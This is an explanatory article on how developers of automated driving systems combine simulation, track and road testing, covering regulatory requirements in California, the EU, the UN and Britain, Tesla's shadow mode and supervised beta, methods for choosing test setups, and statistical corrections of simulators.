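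| The 100 faults that the track can find | Faults found by either method | Faults that reach the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 40 that simulation misses, and 60 others | 200 | 0 |
| 20 that simulation misses, and 80 others | 180 | 20 |
| None that simulation misses | 160 | 40 |

In every row, simulation finds 80% of the faults and track testing finds 50%. In the last row, track testing removes no further faults after simulation, which leaves 40. If supervised road tests also miss these 40, for instance because safety drivers always take over before the fault shows, all 40 will still be present when driverless service begins.

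Different test methods tend to miss the same problems when the same people write the tests. A hazard missing from the team's list of scenarios will be missing from both the simulator and the track. If every run ends when the car stops, neither method can reveal a fault in how the car moves off again. A separate team that works from its own list, or from crash reports, makes these shared gaps less likely.

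Developers can try to estimate how many faults remain with a method that ecologists use to count fish. They test the same unrepaired software in both ways and calculate:

estimated total = (found by simulation × found on the track) / found by both

In the middle row, 80 faults turn up in both simulation and track tests, so the estimate is 160 × 100 / 80 = 200, which is correct. In the last row, all 100 track faults also turn up in simulation, so the estimate is 160. The developer would conclude that no faults were left, although 40 were still in the software.

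### California's stages

Rules California adopted in April 2026 require developers to follow the usual order, testing with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to run a commercial driverless service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires manufacturers to test their vehicles before driving them on public roads. These earlier tests must take place in controlled conditions that resemble each intended ODD as closely as practicable, and the manufacturer must have reasonably determined that the vehicles are safe to operate in each ODD. The manufacturer makes that judgement itself, and the rule sets no number of tests. Every application for a testing permit must include a description of the safety case, which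 covers, among other things, how the company's tests deal with known and unknown dangerous scenarios.

The later stages have minimum mileages. The deployment figures come from California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Permit | Most vehicles | Heavy goods vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless testing | 50,000 miles with a test driver | 500,000 miles with a test driver |
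| Deployment without a driver | 50,000 miles of driverless testing | 500,000 miles of driverless testing |
| Amended operating limits after deployment | 25,000 further miles | 250,000 further miles |

Developers of heavy vehicles may drive up to 400,000 of every 500,000 test miles outside California. Companies must also report collisions and hard braking from their road tests.

These mileages are far too small to prove safety. Human drivers would have about 0.1 reported crashes in 50,000 miles at the national rate that RAND used. If a car covers that distance without a dangerous error, the result shows, with 95% confidence, only that such errors occur less than about once in 17,000 miles. The requirement checks that the car functions in its intended area, and the rest of the evidence has to come from the safety case.

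California's rules are less specific about simulators. Their definition of a safety case lists 14 elements, none of them specifically about simulator accuracy. A company amending an existing deployment permit may use simulation data to support its updated safety case, but it must still drive the further miles. Whether a simulator is credible depends largely on the company's argument and the judgement of the department's reviewers, who can consult outside experts.

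### Europe's test of a simulator

EU law is much more detailed on this point. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems, while national laws govern road trials. The regulation requires road tests for approval to take place "without any risk to other road users", which is impossible to guarantee if taken literally.

An approval authority may accept evidence from simulation, which can add scenarios that are difficult to stage, but it must also conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests. The track tests cover lane changes, cut-ins and collision avoidance. The road tests include junctions, roadworks marked with cones, and stops ordered by an officer, where these fall within the vehicle's operational design domain. Waymo's cars had trouble with both roadworks and a traffic officer in 2026.

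Before simulated results count, the manufacturer has to show that the simulator is credible, in roughly these steps:

1. Define what the simulator is for, which assumptions it makes and where it stops being valid.
2. Check the code and the calculations for errors, and find out which inputs affect the results most.
3. Compare simulated and physical tests, using measures such as detection rates, positions, speeds or the moment of braking.
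4. Estimate the remaining uncertainty and add safety margins to allow for it.

The manufacturer must also be able to exactly reproduce a simulation that contains random elements, so a simulator that varies uncontrollably from run to run would not qualify. The manufacturer records all this in a "simulation handbook". The authority reviews the documents and may carry out its own physical tests.

A careless manufacturer would fail under these rules, but manufacturers still have a lot of discretion. They choose the measures and the required level of agreement, which they have to justify, and may validate the complete simulator or only parts of it, such as the sensor and vehicle models. The suggested measures do not include how often a car passes in simulation but fails the matching physical test. A simulator can therefore look accurate on an approved measure and still give false confidence, as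 happened with Stocco and colleagues' miniature car.

The EU has also limited the number of vehicles at risk by capping registrations under its special scheme for driverless vehicles at 1,500 of each type a year, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The EU is lifting this limit first for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The amendment added tests for parking and left the rules on simulators unchanged.

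### The UN rules and Britain's Act

The UN rules adopted on June 24, 2026 come in two sets, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) and the motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). One is a global technical regulation, which countries still have to write into their own law. The other, UN Regulation 185, would let countries recognise one another's approvals but is not yet in force. United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on July 30, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

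Both sets of rules cover approval and leave permission for road trials to national law. Besides the safety case, tests and monitoring, they require an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. The credibility requirement applies to track and road tests as well as simulators, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

Because the rules set no simple pass mark, two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. A guidance document dated November 13, 2026 is meant to reduce this inconsistency. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that follows vehicle regulation, lists test environments and safety cases among the document's subjects.

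In Britain, a government code of practice advises developers to do enough private testing before a public-road trial to be confident that it adds no risk for other road users. The code is not law. Developers could already run trials with a safety driver before the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 passed. The Act requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It sets no minimum mileage or test for simulators, and leaves most of the method to later regulations.

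In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027 but to allow pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026. Paying passengers could therefore ride in driverless cars before the full authorisation system exists. In California, companies may not charge for rides during testing.

### Human drivers go first

The sequence from simulation to track to road omits the earlier step of recording drives on public roads, which developers need for replay simulators, reconstructed scenes and models of natural traffic. Collecting this data adds little danger beyond that of ordinary driving, and California's basic prohibition applies only to driving in autonomous mode.

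Recordings of human driving have a bias that more miles will not remove. A careful person slows down before reaching a parked van, so the data contain few views of a pedestrian stepping out in front of a car that is going too fast. An ADS that fails to slow down will meet situations that its training data hardly include. Koopman calls this the "human filter" pitfall. A simulator built from the same recordings can have the same gap, which is one reason why software that looks good in simulation still needs supervised driving.

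### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, new software runs in a car driven by a person or an older version of the software. It uses live sensor data to compute driving commands, but the car does not carry them out. When its output differs from what happens, or meets some other condition set by the engineers, the car saves and uploads a short recording. Engineers use these recordings to retrain the software, then send out a new version and repeat the process.

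Tesla has used this method for driver-assistance software in its customers' cars. At an investor event in April 2019, Andrej Karpathy, who then led its AI work, described a neural network that predicts when a car in the next lane is about to cut in. Tesla ran the network silently, collected the cases it got wrong, retrained it and repeated this until it was good enough to use.

A large fleet is attractive because it covers so many miles. If a million cars each drive 30 miles a day, an event that happens once in 10 million miles occurs about three times a day. With a hundred test cars each driving 100 miles a day, it would occur about once every 2.7 years.

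Shadow mode works well for testing predictions like the cut-in, because the car can check them against what happens a few seconds later, whatever the silent software would have done. It is much less informative about planning, because it is an open-loop test, in which the software's decisions don't affect how the car moves. If the software would have passed the van at 25 mph and the driver slowed to 15, the car can record the disagreement, but not whether the software would have stopped in time.

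A disagreement also does not show whether the software or the driver was right. If both miss a hazard, there may be no disagreement and so no upload.

### Customers as supervisors

Tesla goes further by letting customers use unfinished driving software on public roads, provided they watch it and stay ready to take over. It released the beta version of Full Self-Driving to a small group in October 2020, and to all North American buyers of the option in November 2022. The company now calls the product Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

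Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argued in *Master Plan, Part Deux* (2016) for releasing partial automation early. He wrote that such systems, used correctly, were already much safer than a person driving alone, so holding them back would be morally wrong. He also estimated that regulators around the world would want about 6 billion miles of driving before approving full autonomy, and only customers' cars could cover that distance quickly. Customer driving also shows how the software's own mistakes affect what happens next and how other road users react to them, which shadow mode can't show.

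Even if the safety argument is right about supervised driving, it is weak evidence about driverless cars. If the software makes 100 dangerous errors and drivers correct 99 of them, the record shows only one crash. A fair assessment of the supervised product would compare people using it with similar people driving similar cars on the same roads without it.

Koopman has objected for years that this approach makes untrained customers do the work of test drivers and puts other road users at risk without their consent. In California, test drivers need a nearly clean driving record over three years and no conviction for drink- or drug-driving in ten. They must also complete a course that includes practice in recovering from dangerous situations, whereas a Tesla customer needs only a driving licence. Koopman also objects to blaming the driver when a crash follows from a predictable lapse of attention.

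In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because of faults in its Full Self-Driving Beta, which customers were already using on public roads. The software could, for example, drive straight on from a turn-only lane or pass a stop sign without stopping completely. Tesla corrected it over the internet, which is an advantage of a connected fleet, but a track crew could have tested either situation in an afternoon.

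The case for using customers is therefore weakest early in development. If the software makes an error every 1,000 miles, a hundred test cars with trained drivers, each covering 100 miles a day, will encounter about ten errors a day, so the developer doesn't need a million customers. A customer fleet becomes much more valuable when errors occur only once in 10 million miles. By then, however, most drivers will have gone years without seeing the software make a serious mistake, and few are likely to be ready for one. Shadow mode can find some of these rare cases without relying on anyone to monitor the software.

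In the US, manufacturers certify their own cars, so Tesla could release its supervised driving software without prior federal approval. In Europe, supervised systems need approval first. The UN rules for them, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, include an audit, physical tests and a credibility assessment for simulators.

California's new definition of an autonomous vehicle may narrow the difference. It covers vehicles "designed with the goal" of driving without human monitoring, and the department can judge that goal from demonstrations and media reports. A vehicle can count as a test vehicle even with a human supervisor inside. No company is named, and it is unclear whether the definition covers a supervised system in a customer's car. If it did, ordinary owners could no longer supervise the software, because test drivers must be the manufacturer's employees or designees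 and complete its training.

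## How do developers decide which tests to run where?

Developers can choose a test by asking which parts of the car and its surroundings must be real for the result to be trustworthy, then using the cheapest setup that includes them. Software alone is enough to test many planning decisions, while testing braking on a wet road requires real tyres. If developers need both realism and a large number of tests, they can run a few tests both physically and in simulation, then use the differences to correct thousands of simulated results. This can cut the number of physical tests by more than half, but only if the simulator predicts how physical results vary from one test to the next. This method cannot correct for a failure that never occurred in the physical tests. There is no agreed rule for when to stop testing.

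### What practitioners report

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, at nine companies in six countries. The interviewees described test plans that depend on the function under test, its requirements, the ODD, the available data and the maturity of the software. A parking function and a motorway function, for example, need different scenarios, equipment and pass marks. One interviewee starts from the claim the company wants to support and works back to the evidence it needs.

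The interviewees favoured simulation where it was suitable, because physical tests are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. They kept physical tests for questions about hardware, communication delays and sensors. They judged a simulator by its purpose, so one that is good enough for planning may be unsuitable for perception, where shadows and reflections matter. One interviewee pointed out that a neural network can behave differently after engineers compress it to fit the car's computer. Developers who tested the original network on a workstation therefore have to repeat some tests with the compressed one.

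Teams also went back to earlier kinds of test as the software and scenarios changed, but this doesn't help with every failure. One tester described critical failures that appeared only occasionally and were hard to reproduce under identical conditions. The interviewees knew of no general remedy.

Nine interviews can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is. The researchers recruited seven of the nine people through their own contacts, spoke to one person per company and did not check the accounts against company records. None of the interviewees was based in the United States, so the study is a poor guide to how American robotaxi companies choose their tests.

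### The cheapest setup that is valid enough

Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, turned this kind of judgement into a procedure that software could eventually carry out. Like Lambertenghi and colleagues, they compare complete setups component by component instead of relying on labels such as "hardware-in-the-loop". Each component can be real, simulated or emulated, meaning replaced by substitute hardware. *A Method for Classifying Test Bench Configurations in a Scenario-Based Test Approach* (Steimle, Menzel and Maurer, 2019) gives examples of emulation, such as a balloon car in place of a real one and a wetted lane in place of rain.

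The procedure has eight steps:

1. Rule out any test bench that cannot run the system under test.
2. Predict how the test will unfold, and rule out components that are not accurate enough under those conditions.
3. Combine the remaining components into complete setups, allowing for errors that come from connecting them.
4. Give each setup a cost, for example a weighted sum of time and money.
5. Choose the cheapest setup.
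6. Run the test.
7. Check whether any component left the range in which it is accurate.
8. If one did, reject the result, widen the required range and return to step 2.

Steimle and colleagues illustrate this with a motorway test, using invented values. A car is travelling at 120 km/h when another vehicle cuts in 20 metres ahead. The system under test is the car's real driving computer, so a software-only bench is ruled out at step 1. The engineers expect the car to brake gently and stay in its lane, so the vehicle model needs to be accurate only up to 0.5 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration. Three setups qualify: a hardware bench with a simple vehicle model (cost 3), the same bench with a detailed model (cost 4) and a test car (cost 8).

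The engineers run the test with the simple model, but the car changes lanes instead of braking. Its sideways acceleration reaches 3.5 metres per second squared, and the simple model is accurate only up to 3. They have to reject the result, even if the car avoided a collision, and repeat the test with the detailed model, which is accurate up to 8.

The check in step 7 is valuable because engineers can't be sure what an ADS will do. But the acceleration figure comes from the model whose accuracy is in doubt. If the simple model gave 2.9 where a real car would reach 3.5, the engineers would wrongly accept the result. Requiring results to fall below the limit by some margin would reduce that risk.

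A more serious obstacle is that engineers often do not know the range in which a model is accurate. Steimle and colleagues acknowledge that suitable measures exist for only some models, such as those of vehicle movement. They note that, strictly speaking, an automated version of the method would have to reject any model without an objectively established range. Most camera tests would then probably need a real camera. For now, experts must estimate the ranges, so much of the subjective judgement remains.

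Braun, Steimle and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups*, proposed a way to automate the choice between simulation setups. Each simulation model would come with a "contract", a formal description of the conditions it is made for and how accurate it is under them. Each test would have a contract too. A setup would qualify if it covered all the conditions the test requires, with at least the required accuracy. Software could then pick the qualifying setup that needs the least computing and check for contract violations during the run. If no setup qualified, the software could work out what a new model would have to achieve.

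This is still a concept. Braun and colleagues assume that connecting the models adds no errors, which they admit is not always true. Someone would also have to write a contract for every model and every test.

### Four choices

The table applies the procedure to four questions that Steimle and colleagues do not discuss, so the choices are judgements rather than findings.

| Question | What has to be real | Cheapest adequate test |
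| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the planner choose correctly between giving way and going at a junction? | The planning software | Software-in-the-loop, with the true positions of other road users and no camera images |
| Does the car's perception detect a pedestrian against low sun? | The camera, its image processing and the sunlight | Recordings from a parked car on a closed track, with a dummy crossing |
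| Does the car stop in time on a wet road? | Tyres, brakes, vehicle weight and road surface | Vehicle-in-the-loop on a wetted track, with a simulated pedestrian |
| Can ten cars cross a junction together despite late or lost messages? | The radio links, the cars' separate computers and their motion | Ten small-scale cars |

At the junction, the developer can vary the speed and distance of the oncoming car thousands of times in simulation at little cost. But the planner would receive perfect information, whereas real perception software makes errors. In Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian. To check whether such errors or delays matter, the developer can add errors copied from road recordings to the positions and labels, and delay the planner's output by a tenth of a second. If the planner's decisions change, the developer needs to include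 the perception software or the real computer in the test. The test would also be inadequate if real drivers gave way less often than the simulated ones.

The low-sun test doesn't need a closed loop, because it only measures what the perception system detects. A crew can park the car and send the dummy across repeatedly as the sun sinks. At 30 seconds per crossing, they would get about ten recordings for each degree the sun drops. A parked car would not be enough if the problem arose when the car drove out of a shadow and the camera had to adjust its exposure. A simulated camera could replace the real one if it produced the same detection rates at the same sun angles, but the developer would need real recordings to check that. An engineer can test what the car does once the sun has blinded it by blanking out the camera image in a simulator.

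On the wet road, the result depends heavily on friction. The braking formula for the miniature cars gives a car at 50 km/h a stopping distance of 12.3 metres at a friction coefficient of 0.8, and 24.6 metres at 0.4. A simulator that assumed 0.5 when the true value was 0.4 would stop the car almost 5 metres too early. The test therefore needs real tyres and a real road surface, but the pedestrian can be simulated. If the developer suspects that spray or reflections hide pedestrians from the camera, the test also needs a physical dummy. Once simulated stopping distances match measured ones at several speeds and water depths, most of the remaining tests can move to simulation. These simulated tests should stay within the measured range, because a car can suddenly start to aquaplane at higher speeds.

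For the ten cars, software alone can expose errors in the logic that decides which car goes first. Miniature cars add real radio delays and imperfect driving without the expense of ten full-size cars and their safety drivers, but the developer has to allow for the fact that a given delay matters about three times as much at 1:10 scale. If the cars' motion is not in doubt, ten computers with radios on a bench would be cheaper still. If lorries and buildings might block the signal, a laboratory test is too easy, and the developer needs real transmitters at street distances, perhaps on two or three full-size cars that exchange messages with simulated ones.

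### Correcting a simulator with a few physical tests

Developers often want to estimate a single figure, such as the average distance the car keeps from pedestrians, from a few physical tests and many simulated ones. A statistical technique called control variates uses tests run both physically and in simulation to correct the simulated average. If the results were pooled without this correction, the simulator's errors would dominate the estimate.

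Suppose a developer picks 36 scenarios at random and runs each one both physically and in simulation. The car keeps an average distance of 3.0 metres in the physical tests and 3.5 metres in the simulated ones. In thousands of other scenarios run only in simulation, the average is 3.8 metres. The simulator overstated the distance by an average of 0.5 metres in the paired tests, so the developer subtracts that from 3.8 to get a corrected estimate of 3.3 metres. This is higher than the physical average because the 36 scenarios happened to be harder than usual, which the developer could not have known without the larger simulated sample.

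Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, a paper from NVIDIA, apply this technique to cars and robots. With n paired tests and k additional simulated ones, the estimate is:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) × Σ βG′ⱼ

Fᵢ is the physical result of paired test i, Gᵢ is the simulated result of the same test, and G′ⱼ is the result of additional simulated test j. The factor β determines how strongly the simulated results influence the estimate, and was 1 in the example. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is:

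variance = (Var(F)/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n))

Var(F)/n is the variance from the physical tests alone, and ρ is the correlation between paired results. With unlimited simulation, k/(k + n) approaches 1, so the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times Var(F)/n. The table shows how many paired tests are as informative as 100 physical tests without simulation.

| Correlation ρ | With unlimited simulation | With 400 additional simulated tests |
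| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 84 | 87 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 36 | 43 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 13 |

A few hundred simulated tests already provide most of the benefit, after which a better simulator helps much more than additional runs.

A simulator's correlation with physical tests can differ from how often it agrees with them. A simulator that always overstates the distance by half a metre is never right, yet its correlation with the physical tests is 1, and the correction removes the error completely. Now suppose a car fails 1% of its physical tests and 1% of its simulated ones, and half of the failures in each set occur in the same tests. The simulator agrees with the physical result 99% of the time, but the correlation is only about 0.49, so the developer would still need 76 physical tests instead of 100.

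### How much it has saved

Luo and colleagues tested the technique on real driving, using 138 recorded passages through intersections, a simulated reconstruction of each and 781 additional simulations. The real and simulated values for the shortest distance to another vehicle had a correlation of 0.995. The 138 pairs gave as precise an average as 807 real passages alone would have given.

Those conditions favoured a high correlation, because the simulator had rebuilt each scene from a recording of the same drive, and the distance to other vehicles depends largely on where those vehicles were. The average distance was also about 10 metres, which is typical of ordinary driving, so the result is not evidence that the correlation would be as high for near misses.

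Simulation was much less successful in the same paper's 200 trials of how accurately a four-legged robot followed speed commands. The correlation between simulation and reality was 0.07, which made the simulator practically useless. Luo and colleagues then trained a neural network on 50 of the trials to predict the physical result from the simulated one and the command, and the correlation rose to 0.62. They write that achieving the same precision without simulation would have taken 38% more physical tests, but this figure appears to exclude the 50 training trials. The variance fell by only about 6%.

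Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, used a related method, prediction-powered inference, on a robot arm that picks up objects. With 60 paired trials, they saved over 25% of the physical trials at a correlation of 0.72, over 20% at 0.59, and none at about zero.

The variance formula would give a saving of nearly half at a correlation of 0.72. The paper's method saves less, partly because it offers a stronger guarantee that its confidence intervals remain valid in small samples. In the paper's experiments, the intervals from control variates seemed to become less reliable with more simulated runs. A developer with only a few dozen physical tests should therefore be suspicious of a very narrow interval.

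### Failures missing from the paired tests

Suppose the real car has a fault that appears in 1 of every 1,000 scenarios, and the simulator does not reproduce it. There is a 90% chance that 100 paired tests contain no such failure. Developers then have no reason from these results to correct the simulator for the fault, and further simulated tests make the wrong estimate look more precise.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem for checks of a simulator's accuracy. When failures are rare, a small sample of real driving will usually contain none, so a simulator that also misses them can pass the check.

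Their worked example, with invented numbers, uses near misses because they are common enough to compare. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The developer wants 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but the data support only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises this to 91%. The check succeeds only after the developer improves the simulator, which then produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%). Even so, similar rates do not show that the same scenarios caused near misses on the road and in simulation.

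Control variates also depend on how the developer picks the physical tests. Luo and colleagues assume that all scenarios come at random from the conditions in which the car will drive, but developers often prefer to stage the interesting ones. If the simulator is accurate in ordinary traffic but poor in emergencies, and all 36 physical tests are emergencies, the correction will be wrong for the average drive. The technique also estimates only averages, and a car can keep a comfortable average distance from pedestrians even if it hits one.

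### Searching cheap and costly simulators together

A developer who wants to find faults, rather than estimate how often the car fails, doesn't need a random sample. Search software can start with a set of scenarios, keep the most dangerous, vary their speeds and distances, and repeat. It makes sense to do this in a fast, simple simulator and confirm the failures in a detailed one, but this finds only the failures that the fast simulator reproduces.

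Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, tested searches for failures in two driving systems across three scenarios. Their simple simulators gave the software the true positions of other road users and ran about two to four times as fast as the detailed ones. In a scenario where a slower car cuts in, six searches in the simple simulator ran nearly 3,700 tests and found no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches that used only the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures each.

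The researchers therefore trained a classifier on 592 scenarios, each run in both simulators, to predict whether the two would agree on a new one. A scenario went to the simple simulator only if the classifier predicted that they would probably agree. The others went straight to the detailed simulator. In the same search time, this method found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as detailed simulation alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. Collecting the training data took 7.4 hours for one of the driving systems, and a developer might have to repeat that after a major software update.

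When the simulators agreed, it was mostly on passes, and both reported a failure in only 1.7% of the scenarios. When the researchers reran a sample of passes from the simple simulator, 20% in the emergency-braking scenario and 16% in a motorway scenario were failures. That is tolerable when the aim is to find many faults quickly, but it would be unacceptable as evidence that those scenarios are safe. A "confirmed" failure has only been confirmed in a better simulator, so the developer still has to stage the most important failures on a track.

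Zhao and colleagues (2025) show that targeted tests do better than sampling scenarios as they occur on the road only if they are more likely to hit the fault. Suppose a developer divides the tests equally among 100 types of scenario, and one type contains a fault. Random sampling would spend five times as many tests on that type if it makes up 5% of normal driving, but only a tenth as many if it makes up 0.1%. A fault in a common type of scenario also tends to affect more journeys, so repairing many faults in rare scenarios can improve safety less than repairing a few in common ones.

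### When to stop

The companies in the interview study combined requirements, measures of scenario coverage, mileage and engineering experience to decide when they had tested enough. Some interviewees also looked at whether the car kept behaving as expected as mileage accumulated. Time and budget also influenced the decision and sometimes forced teams to accept known limitations.

ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that can arise even when nothing in the car is broken, contains a more definite rule. As *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains, the car has to cover a set distance without a hazardous event. The distance comes from the formula that RAND used for deaths, with the acceptable rate of hazardous events in place of the human death rate. If the acceptable rate is one event per million miles, the car has to drive about 3 million miles for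 95% confidence. That is practical if the routes include the relevant dangerous situations and the software doesn't change during the test.

*WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a rule for when to stop testing in simulators based on learned world models, which could run forever. The tester stops when a recent batch of runs adds little scenario coverage and reveals few new kinds of failure, and the uncertainty in the estimated failure rate is small. The world model must also have produced few faulty scenes, and no required category may have an unresolved gap.

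The tester must choose every threshold, and the rule applies only to what the world model can generate. If the model never generates an officer waving traffic through a red light, and nobody has listed that as a required category, all three quantities can stabilize even though the car can't handle that situation. Zhao and colleagues argue that the decision to stop should depend on how much remaining risk the assessor will accept. One interviewee stressed judging results against requirements set before a test campaign begins, which at least keeps a team from picking a threshold that its results already meet.
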